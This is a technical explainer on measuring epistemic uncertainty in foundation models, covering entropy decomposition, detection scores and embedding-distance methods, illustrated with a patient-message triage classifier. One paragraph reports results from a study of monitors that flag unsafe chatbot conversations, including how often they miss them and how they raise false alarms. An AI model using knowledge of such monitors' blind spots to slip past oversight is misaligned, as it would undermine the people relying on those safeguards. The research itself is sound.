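# Diagnosing epistemic uncertainty in foundation models: embedding density, disagreement between seeds and fine-tuning instability

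## What epistemic uncertainty is and how a warning signal is scored

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Chatbots, image generators and many medical text classifiers run on such models. A foundation model answers almost any input, and its answer can be just as fluent when the input resembles nothing in the training data. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* that even extremely large models remain bounded by their training data and can still give confident wrong answers in rare cases. Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that comes from what a model has not learned. Diagnosing it means finding the inputs where this uncertainty is high, preferably before anyone acts on the output.

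Researchers use three signals to diagnose epistemic uncertainty. Embedding density measures how closely known examples surround a new input in the model's internal representations. Seed divergence measures how much models disagree on an input when they differ only in the random choices made during training. Fine-tuning instability measures how much the results vary when a developer adapts the same model to the same data several times.

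### A model that sorts patient messages

A small, real system can illustrate most of the terms. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) wanted to sort patients' messages to an online health service into four classes: self-care, schedule a visit, urgent review by a clinician, and emergency referral. One of their systems started from BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text that is tiny by current standards.

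Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage. The developer feeds a network a very large body of unlabeled text, hides parts of it, and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the hidden parts well. BioBERT was pretrained on biomedical writing, so its weights already reflect which symptoms, drugs and diagnoses tend to occur together, but they contain nothing yet about triage.

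Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of examples of a specific task. Zhou and Li added a new output layer to BioBERT, with one output for each of four classes, and trained the model for ten passes over 700 labelled messages. The resulting classifier reads a message and returns a probability for each class. Developers also fine-tune bigger models. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights, on ten successive batches of roughly 11,700 clinical examples each. Zhou and Li's 700 messages cover very little of what a patient might write about, so a warning signal would be useful for their classifier.

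An embedding is the vector of internal activations with which the model represents an input. The network computes this long list of numbers from each message before it produces the four probabilities, and the list is a point in a space with many dimensions. In *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports* (2026), each report becomes 768 numbers, read off at a special marker that the model places before the text, and the reports together form what the study calls a point cloud. A new message can fall inside such a cloud, at its edge or far away from it. Models that generate text have one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so the embedding of an answer depends on which tokens and layers one chooses.

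A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training. Zhou and Li used 42. When a developer fine-tunes a classifier like theirs, the seed typically sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the messages, while the pretrained weights are the same in every run. A pretraining seed sets the starting values of the whole network. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, varying both the starting weights and the composition of the data batches. Accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, but individual multiple-choice answers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

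An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task whose predictions are compared or averaged. Few people can afford to pretrain a large model ten times, so the models in an ensemble often share a single pretrained starting point. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) note in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, that the models in their ensembles then differ only because of randomness in the training steps. Resampling, by contrast, draws several answers from one fixed model without changing its weights.

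### Gaps in knowledge and ambiguity in the world

Aleatoric uncertainty, unlike epistemic uncertainty, exists because the outcome itself is random or ambiguous. Yang and colleagues give the example of a fair coin, where no amount of extra training data will improve on a prediction of 50% heads. In the triage case, a patient who writes only "my head has hurt since yesterday" leaves out severity, medical history and much else, so careful readers could reasonably choose different classes. Zhou and Li had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial language model, label 300 test messages, and then changed 114 of those labels (38%) on review. Some of the changes surely corrected plain mistakes by the model, so the 38% doesn't measure ambiguity, but it does suggest that the right class is often not obvious.

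Epistemic uncertainty would be high for a message about a drug that appears nowhere in the training text. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model trained mostly on English that receives a question in a language with little written material. Training on more text in that language would reduce the uncertainty, whereas training on more copies of the vague headache message would do little to reduce uncertainty about the headache.

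Both conditions can produce the same output. A classifier that returns 50% "self-care" and 50% "schedule a visit" may have correctly learned that such messages split evenly, or it may have learned nothing relevant. Comparing the outputs of several models can distinguish these cases, at least partly, but a single set of probabilities cannot.

### Splitting the uncertainty in bits

The standard tool is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

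$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, as in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024). A prediction has entropy 0 if it puts all the probability on one class, 1 if it splits the probability evenly between two classes, and 2 if it splits it evenly among the four triage classes.

Now take M models that answer the same input with distributions p₁ to p_M, and call their average p̄. Then

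$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The left side is the entropy of the average prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual members' predictions, which measures how uncertain the models are on their own. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model. Depeweg and colleagues applied this old identity from information theory to neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017). It is now the default, although Wimmer, Sale and colleagues question whether its two terms are the right measures in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022).

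Suppose two triage models choose between "self-care" and "schedule a visit". One predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model has entropy 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, so the average entropy is also 0.469 bits. Subtracting this from the total leaves 0.531 bits of mutual information. If both models predict (0.5, 0.5), the total is still 1 bit, but the average entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.

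| Model A | Model B | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) interprets the mutual information as the drop in uncertainty about the label that would follow from knowing the model's parameters. In the first row, learning which of the two models to trust would reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. In the second row, it would not reduce the uncertainty at all, because the models make the same prediction.

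In the third row, the two models agree, so the epistemic term is 0. It would be 0 even if both were wrong, because the formula measures only disagreement among the trained models. In theory, the average covers every setting of the weights that is plausible given the data. An ensemble replaces these with a few members, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains, and the number of members limits how large the epistemic term can be. With a single model the term is always zero, as *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes about its own baseline. With two models it can never exceed 1 bit, however many classes there are.

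The entropy formula is also limited in practice because it sums over a fixed list of classes. A chatbot that writes free text has no such list, and two differently worded answers may mean the same thing, so the formula cannot be applied to its answers without further work.

### Scoring a warning signal

Mutual information, a distance between embeddings and a count of disreeing runs each give one number per input, and a higher number is supposed to indicate a problem. To test that, an evaluator needs inputs already known to be either target cases, which the signal should catch, or non-target cases. This literature mainly uses three measures to score the signal.

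AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the signal ranks a random target case above a random non-target case. For example, a model might give five triage answers, with the wrong ones as the targets. The two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three right ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Kang and colleagues tested 16 methods on 1,000 trivia questions answered by the language model LLaMA-3 8B, again with wrong answers as the targets, and the AUROC values ranged from 0.523 to 0.861.

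AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, but a working monitor uses only one. Recall at a fixed false positive rate measures performance at a single threshold. The evaluator sets the threshold so that only a small share of the non-target cases, often 1%, exceed it, and then counts how many target cases do. With 1,000 ordinary messages, a 1% rate allows 10 false alarms. If 90 of 200 target messages score above the same threshold, recall is 45%. A signal can have a high AUROC and still miss every target case at a low false positive rate. If it scores every target case above 90% of the ordinary messages but below the remaining 10%, its AUROC is 0.90 and its recall at a 1% false positive rate is zero.

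Even with good recall, a detector can raise mostly false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose a clinic receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are target cases. At 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate, staff would get 45 true alarms and 999 false ones.

The prediction-rejection ratio asks what a user gains by discarding the most uncertain answers. It is the share of a perfect score's gain that the signal achieves:

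$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{signal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}} .$$

Each AUC here is the area under a curve that shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as more are removed. The same five triage answers can serve as an example.

| Answers discarded | Accuracy of the rest, using the signal | Using a perfect score | At random, on average |
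|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.803 | 0.870 | 0.60 |

If we use the mean of each column as its area, the ratio is (0.803 − 0.60) / (0.870 − 0.60), or about 0.75. A ratio of zero means that discarding by the signal is no better than discarding at random, and a negative ratio means that it is worse.

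The prediction-rejection ratio and AUROC can rank methods differently. In Kang and colleagues' trivia test, Self-Detection, which rephrases the question and checks whether the answers stay consistent, scored higher than the probability-based method MARS on AUROC (0.780 to 0.763) but lower on the prediction-rejection ratio (0.590 to 0.635). The ratio penalizes confident errors more heavily because a wrong answer with a very low uncertainty score stays in the kept set until the end, when few answers remain and each one counts for more.

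### The score depends on the target

All of these numbers depend on what we decide the signal should catch. In the example of the five answers, the messages that scored 0.9 and 0.6 might be in a dialect absent from the training data, while the other three are ordinary. The model got the 0.6 message right and the ordinary message at 0.4 wrong. The same five scores give an AUROC of 0.83 when the target is wrong answers and 1.0 when it is unfamiliar messages.

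Larger benchmarks show the same dependence on the task. Hofman and colleagues tested a "sub-ensemble", in which ten output layers share one network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When the task was to withhold doubtful answers, the sub-ensemble scored 0.994 on the area under the accuracy curve, about the same as the 0.993 of an ordinary single model. When the task was to spot images from other datasets, its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than guessing, while the single model scored 0.87 to 0.91. The two results are not perfectly comparable, because the benchmark used total uncertainty for the first task and epistemic uncertainty for the second, and because an accurate classifier gets a high area even if it discards answers at random. Still, the 0.994 alone would have been a very misleading guide to how well the method detects unfamiliar images.

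*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner example. To catch unsafe chatbot conversations of kinds absent from the monitor's training data, the team combined a safety classifier with a measure of how far a conversation's embedding lies from those of familiar safe ones. This raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8% at a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations. The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of a set of harmless conversations that the team had translated into Swahili. That is far too many false alarms for a monitor of unsafe conversations, but a nearly perfect result for a detector of unfamiliar input, since the training conversations were not in Swahili. When the team added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the examples that define what counts as familiar, the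 share of Swahili conversations flagged fell to 7.6%, while recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%.

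## Unfamiliar inputs, wrong answers and missing knowledge are different things

The Swahili conversations that set off Feng and colleagues' monitor were unfamiliar but harmless. People use warning signals to find inputs unlike the training data, to find wrong answers, and to find places where more data would reduce the uncertainty. Some invented messages to a triage classifier like Zhou and Li's show how easily one of these can occur without the others.

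If the training set holds forty messages like the vague headache message, and clinicians labeled half of them "self-care" and half "schedule a visit", then the message is a very familiar input. The classifier still gives each class 50%, and its choice is wrong about half the time.

Now a farm worker writes that a machine has torn off two fingers. The training set contains nothing about farm machinery, but it contains other severe injuries, and the classifier correctly picks emergency referral. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *JUCAL*, which presents a method for adjusting the uncertainty of ensembles. The training data cover electronic components at 10 to 120 °C, and every component above 100 °C failed. A component at 500 °C is very far from the data, yet we can be fairly certain that it will fail too.

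Finally, suppose a careless labeller marked thirty messages about jaw pain and sweating as self-care, although these symptoms can be signs of a heart attack. The thirty-first such message is familiar, and the classifier confidently gives the wrong answer. More labels from the same person would make it more confident in that answer.

| Message | Unfamiliar? | Answer wrong? | Would more of the same data help? |
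|---|---|---|---|
| Vague headache | No | About half the time | No |
| Farm injury | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Jaw pain | No | Yes | No |
| Newly approved drug | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

The last row is probably what most people mean by epistemic uncertainty. Embedding distance may flag the drug and the farm injury, although networks sometimes map unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones. The jaw pain should not stand out by embedding distance, and models trained on the same bad labels will tend to agree about it.

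### Each target has its own best score

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) derived the ideal signal for each task, assuming we knew everything about the data. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, the ideal signal is how common an input is among the outside data divided by how common it is among the familiar data. No other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at a given false positive rate. The ratio doesn't depend on the correct labels.

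For the other tasks, they split the model's expected loss on an input x into two parts:

$$T(x) = A(x) + E(x) .$$

A is the loss that the best possible predictor would still have, and E is the regret, the extra loss caused by the model's imperfections. For the headache message, A is high and E is zero. For the jaw pain, E is nearly all of the loss. Someone who wants to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong should rank inputs by T, while someone looking for missing knowledge should rank them by E.

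Choosing which inputs to label requires another score, which measures how much each label would reduce the retrained model's error over all inputs. A label can do little to reduce that error, even where the regret is large, if similar inputs almost never occur.

Measuring regret requires the true probabilities. Paplhám's team approximated them with CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well each detected regret, and again by how well each detected unfamiliar images. The rank correlation between the two lists (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones and 0.04 when they did not. The regret rankings from two different seeds correlated at 0.93, so chance in training doesn't explain the low correlations.

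By contrast, the methods ranked almost identically at avoiding errors and at finding regret, with a correlation of 0.96. This was because regret made up 69% of the loss in this data, and the images with the highest loss were nearly always those with the highest regret. On Treeversity#6, a collection of tree images, regret made up only 23% of the loss for networks trained on the full spread of human labels, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25. A method can therefore look good at measuring epistemic uncertainty just because its test set contains little ambiguity.

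Even the true regret is a poor guide to which images to label. On several real-world image collections, choosing images by their true regret did about as well as choosing at random, or worse. It beat random choice on a dataset of guessed ages, but standard scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally did better in both cases.

### A hidden bit that more data never reveals

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual measure of it. The definition, in Kendall and Gal's much-cited 2017 wording, is "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". The measure is mutual information.

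The proof uses an example with two inputs, X = 0 and X = 1. A single fair coin toss fixes a hidden bit J at 0 or 1. Labels at X = 0 are fresh coin flips independent of J, while the label at X = 1 always equals J. All the training data come from X = 0, and we want to predict the label at X = 1.

After n training labels, the probability of the observed sequence is 2⁻ⁿ whether J is 0 or 1. Bayes' rule then gives

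$$P(J=1 \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 2^{-n}}{\tfrac12 \cdot 2^{-n} + \tfrac12 \cdot 2^{-n}} = \tfrac12 ,$$

so the data leave us exactly where we started. The total uncertainty about the label at X = 1 is 1 bit. Anyone who knew J would have no uncertainty, so the aleatoric term is 0 and the mutual information is the full 1 bit.

| Training data | Total | Aleatoric term | Mutual information |
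|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A million labels from X = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One label from X = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

That is Young's Theorem 1. Theorem 3 draws the consequence. According to the measure, all of this uncertainty is epistemic. According to the definition, none of it is, because no amount of training data removes it. It would then have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric term is zero. (These are the values for ideal Bayesian reasoning; a trained ensemble may report almost none of the mutual information, as Young also proves.)

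Theorem 2 adds label noise. If the label at X = 1 matches J 90% of the time, the two hypotheses predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), as the two triage models did in the earlier entropy example. The mutual information is therefore 0.531 bits, and no number of labels from X = 0 changes it. One label from X = 1 reduces it to 0.211 bits, and ten reduce it to below 0.01.

Suppose the clinic's website sends all pregnant patients to a different service. Years of logged messages might then include almost nothing about how pregnancy changes the right response to a headache, while a few labelled messages from the other service would provide a good deal of that information.

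The result is exact only if the training data never include X = 1. Young shows that if even a small share of inputs have X = 1, the uncertainty eventually shrinks toward zero, as the usual definition requires, but this can take a long time. With the same 10% noise and one input in 100,000 coming from X = 1, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains, on average, after 78,000 labels. The broad data behind a foundation model probably include at least a trace of most subjects, so this slow decline seems more relevant to such models than the exact result.

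Young replaces the two-way split with three categories. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even if we know the hidden facts. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data from the same source. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away only if we change where the data come from. The vague headache, the new drug and the pregnant patient are rough examples of the three, in that order.

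This matters for anyone with a labelling budget, because you can't tell from a single epistemic score whether to collect more data or different data. Checking calibration doesn't help either, since a model that predicts 50% at X = 1 is perfectly calibrated if J is 1 half the time, as it is here.

More data can even increase the epistemic term. Young gives an example with two independent fair bits, J and the label Y. At first, knowing J wouldn't help us predict Y, so the 1 bit of uncertainty about Y is all aleatoric. Then a sensor reports whether J and Y differ. Our uncertainty about Y is still 1 bit, but learning J would now remove it, so all of it has become epistemic.

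### Reducible by which data?

One could object that nobody means the definition so literally, since "reducible" means reducible by some data, and one label from X = 1 is some data. Young replies that this concedes the point, because once any data count, the definition no longer conflicts with the measure but also no longer specifies which data to collect. Young adds that the literal reading persists in systems that respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same source, in experiments that validate an estimate by showing that it falls as the dataset grows, and in at least one estimator that has this fall built into its formula.

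Heiss and colleagues gave ensembles of fine-tuned language models more training examples on six text classification tasks. The estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six tasks for their larger ensembles and on five for the smaller ones. This is good evidence that the estimate responds to uncertainty that more examples can reduce, but it can't show how the estimate behaves when the missing facts are outside the data source.

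The reply is less convincing about labelling. Many systems request labels for the inputs they flag. If a flagged input is at X = 1, the system gets the label it needs. Young's criticism applies when the pool of inputs available for labelling contains nothing from X = 1.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, had already tied reducibility to a way of collecting data. (Young doesn't claim the general idea as new, only the proof and the counterexample.) They start from a decision and a loss function. Uncertainty, written h, is the loss we expect, by our own beliefs, when we act as well as those beliefs allow. With squared error h is the variance, and with logarithmic loss it is the entropy. The expected reduction from m new observations is

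$$\text{reduction}(\pi, m) = h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\, h[p_{n+m}] ,$$

where p_n is the prediction after n observations and π is the policy for collecting new ones. In Young's example, the policy "sample from X = 0" gives a reduction of 0 for every m, and "take one label from X = 1" gives 1 bit. Without a policy, the question of how much uncertainty is reducible has no definite answer.

What counts as data also varies. Yang and colleagues say that suitable examples in a language model's prompt can reduce epistemic uncertainty without further training. Heiss and colleagues avoid the phrase "more data" because it could mean more examples or more information about each example. If we predict house sales from price and floor area alone, more sales records won't explain why houses with the same price and floor area sell differently, but adding the location might. They count the uncertainty that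 the location would remove as aleatoric, so they also avoid calling aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible".

Bickford Smith and colleagues complain more broadly that researchers use two words for too many quantities, and separate a model's uncertainty from its performance and from the spread in the data. Suppose a model gives the vague headache message a 99% chance of "self-care" when clinicians split evenly between two classes. The model's uncertainty is 0.08 bits, the spread in the labels is 1 bit, and the model's expected logarithmic loss is 3.33 bits. Calculating the last two numbers requires outside labels, so the model alone can't show that its confidence is misplaced.

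They also argue that mutual information is only an estimate, and sometimes a bad one, of how far uncertainty will fall in the long run. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, the mutual information between the next toss and the bias is 0.28 bits. Yet endless tossing will remove the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the next toss if the coin has two heads, and none if it is fair. In their simulations, this error was large with few observations and shrank as data accumulated. Choosing inputs to label by mutual information nevertheless worked better than choosing them by entropy in their active-learning experiments. They suggest this is because mutual information tracks how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which is what matters over a short horizon.

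### Does the divide depend on the model?

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a die roll, the textbook case of chance, is deterministic given enough microscopic detail, so it is random only relative to a model that omits that detail. The paper cautions against generalizing this, because some physical theories contain randomness that no richer model would remove.

Conversations further blur the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, ICLR Blogposts 2025) considers a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. If the patient with the headache has logged off, the uncertainty about the right class is aleatoric, because the message contains no more information, but it looks reducible if the chatbot can ask about a fever or a stiff neck. The article cites the engineers Der Kiureghian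 and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the two labels mostly serve to show which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) shows that whether uncertainty is labelled epistemic or aleatoric can depend on deployment alone. If the clinic will deploy one of the two disagreeing triage models discussed earlier but hasn't decided which, their 0.531 bits of disagreement are epistemic because they are uncertainty about the choice of model. If it will deploy the models' average, there is no choice left to be uncertain about. The average's entropy of 1 bit, conventionally called aleatoric, then includes the 0.531 bits of disagreement.

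Researchers disagree on whether a given state of knowledge has high or low epistemic uncertainty. In Young's example, only two hypotheses remain, one assigning probability 1 to label 0 and the other assigning probability 1 to label 1. Measured by mutual information, epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum. Kirchhof and colleagues note that under the axioms of Wimmer and colleagues it should be close to zero, because the data have ruled out every other hypothesis. A density measure would give neither answer, since it depends on how many training examples lie near the input.

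Heiss and colleagues would rate the uncertainty in this case as high and not worry about the exact ranking. Common networks tend to push their probabilities toward 0 or 1 far from the training data, so disagreement between such extreme predictions usually means the input is unfamiliar. It rarely reflects real knowledge that the label is free of noise. Their rule is sensible for a practical alarm, but it does not settle the definition.

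### Do more flexible models remove the conflict?

Some researchers defend the distinction. According to Alamri's team, Sale and colleagues (2026) consider it sound and attribute the problems to current mathematical frameworks. Heiss and colleagues answer a criticism about models that are too simple. If an ensemble of straight lines is fitted to curved data, every member will make nearly the same mistakes, and those mistakes will be counted as noise even though a better kind of model would remove them. Heiss and colleagues reply that this inconsistency vanishes with sufficiently expressive models, since a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function.

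In *Position*, a paper arguing that current methods are fundamentally incomplete, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) accept that flexible networks can represent the right function. They object that a network trained on finite data may still fail to find it, partly because of regularization, the constraints that keep it from fitting noise. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates quickly and has almost no noise on the left side. The networks smoothed over the oscillations, and the resulting error appeared in the ensemble's aleatoric estimate, while its epistemic estimate stayed low where the prediction was wrong. Heiss and colleagues acknowledge a similar effect, writing that too much regularization usually makes ensembles overestimate aleatoric and underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

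Flexibility doesn't matter in Young's example. The ideal reasoner there already has the right model of the world, including both possible values of J. It is missing one observation, which a larger network wouldn't supply.

The size of the ensemble also affects how uncertainty can be split into epistemic and aleatoric terms. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a finite ensemble can't produce every combination of the two. If two models average 90% for one of two classes, they disagree most when one gives it 100% and the other 80%. The mutual information (epistemic) is then 0.108 bits and the average entropy (aleatoric) is 0.361 bits, so the aleatoric term has to be larger. Ten models could reach the same average if nine predicted one class and one predicted the other, all with full confidence, and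 then the whole 0.469 bits would be epistemic.

Critics also point out that aleatoric and epistemic estimates are highly correlated. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a test of twelve methods in which the rank correlation between the two was always at least 0.8. Paplhám and colleagues answer that this isn't necessarily a failure, because the true quantities can also be correlated, as they were on CIFAR-10H (0.87). A fairer test needs data where the true quantities clearly differ, and they found only two such datasets, Treeversity#6 and Pig. On these, they measured how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-off between avoiding errors and avoiding regret. Combining a method's two estimates narrowed this gap by a median of only 9% and 4% on the two datasets, compared with using the better estimate alone.

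## How distance and density in embedding space are computed

Measuring disagreement requires several trained models. Distance and density in embedding space require only one, together with a set of examples that count as familiar. The methods differ in detail but follow the same steps:

1. Choose a reference set, the examples whose embeddings define what is familiar. For the triage classifier, this could be the 700 labelled messages.
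2. Choose where to read the embedding: at which layer, and from one token or as an average over several.
3. Run the reference set through the model and fit a description of the resulting point cloud, such as its mean and spread. The model's weights stay the same.
4. Run a new input through the model and compute how far its embedding lies from the cloud, or how dense the cloud is at that point.
5. Raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

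In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) applied these steps to classifiers that sort requests to a dialogue system. One of their datasets has 15,000 training requests of 150 kinds, plus test requests that fit none of the 150. The classifier always assigns a request to one of the kinds it was trained on, so the detector rejects any request whose distance reaches a threshold θ.

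### Choosing a layer and tokens

For a language model, step 2 leaves many options. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied models that summarize or translate text. These models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The team averaged the final-layer vectors of each:

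$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i , \qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i .$$

Here h₁ to h_L are the encoder's vectors for the L input tokens, and g₁ to g_T are the decoder's vectors for the T output tokens. A detector can score the input embedding z before the model generates any output, but it has to wait for the output embedding w, which also reflects the model's answer.

Most chatbots have only a decoder. For these, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) suggests averaging the last layer's vectors over all generated tokens. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compares three other choices: the last token's vector at the last layer, an average over all tokens and layers, and a separate average over tokens for each layer.

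*LPDS* (2026), which tests language models on variations of reasoning problems, computes one of its distances by averaging the input tokens' fixed vectors from the model's embedding table, without using the layers. This average ignores word order, so "pain before eating, not after" and "pain after eating, not before" get the same embedding. The two messages can have different embeddings at a later layer.

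Layer depth also affects what counts as unusual. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, point out that each layer can discard information about the input but can't add any. An early layer may still encode spelling and punctuation, while a late layer mostly keeps what the task requires. They found that densities at shallow layers label more new data as unfamiliar, and that densities at deeper layers behave more like the uncertainty of an ensemble. A triage message typed in capitals might therefore look unusual at an early layer but not at a late one.

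### Distance scaled by the spread of the data

Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, but a point cloud can be wide in one direction and narrow in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If μ is the mean of the reference embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction, the distance of a new embedding z is

$$D(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu) .$$

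Strictly speaking, this is the squared distance, but papers on this topic usually omit the square root, which wouldn't change the ranking.

Suppose embeddings have just two dimensions, and the reference set has mean (0, 0), variance 4 horizontally and variance 0.25 vertically. Point A is at (3, 0) and point B is at (0, 1.5). A is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but

$$D(A) = \frac{3^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{0.25} = 2.25 , \qquad D(B) = \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{1.5^2}{0.25} = 9 .$$

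A is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and B is 3, so B is the more unusual point. Real clouds are rarely lined up with the axes, but Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) show in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* that the formula keeps the same structure. It rotates the axes to match the cloud, divides each squared coordinate by the variance in that direction, and adds up the results.

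The distance also gives a density if we assume that the cloud is Gaussian, meaning it has the bell-curve shape of a normal distribution. With natural logarithms and d dimensions,

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi) + \tfrac12 \log|\Sigma| + \tfrac12 D(z) .$$

The first two terms are the same for every input, so ranking by distance and by density gives the same order. In the example, the density at A is about 29 times the density at B, since e^((9 − 2.25)/2) ≈ 29.

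Values of D from different models aren't comparable. D averages exactly d, the number of dimensions, across the reference set, so a distance of 800 is ordinary for an embedding of 768 numbers but would be enormous in the two-dimensional example.

High dimensions also make the covariance matrix hard to estimate. The 700 triage messages can vary in at most 699 independent directions, so if each embedding has 768 numbers, the matrix has no inverse and the formula fails. A common remedy is principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. Postels and colleagues used it before fitting their densities. Robust density estimation, another method in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, also reduces the dimensions this way, then estimates the covariance from the most tightly packed subset of the reference points so that a few outliers can't inflate the estimate.

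Averaging token embeddings can hide a single unusual token. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine at (0, 0) and one at (0, 5), and the cloud from the example describes both single tokens and averages. The average embedding is (0, 0.5), which has a distance of only 1. If we average the tokens' individual distances instead, we get 10, because the unusual token has a distance of 100. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) develops scores from the distances of individual tokens. *From Signals to Transfer* describes a variant called SATMD, which fits a Gaussian at every layer and keeps the mean token distance from each layer.

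### One centre for each class

A single mean can be misleading when the data form several clusters. Suppose the self-care messages are centred at (−4, 0) and equally many emergency messages at (4, 0), and each class has a variance of 1 in each direction. The overall mean is (0, 0), where there are hardly any messages. The overall horizontal variance is 1 + 4² = 17, so the distance formula gives 0 at the mean and 16/17, or 0.94, for a typical emergency message at (4, 0).

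The class-conditional version measures the distance to the nearest class centre instead:

$$D_{\text{class}}(z) = \min_k \,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k) ,$$

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i , \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{i:\,y_i=k} (z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^{\top} .$$

Here μ_k is the mean of the N_k reference examples in class k, and N is the total number of reference examples. All classes share one covariance matrix because a rare class may have too few examples for a separate estimate. The midpoint now has a distance of 16, and the typical emergency message has a distance of 0.

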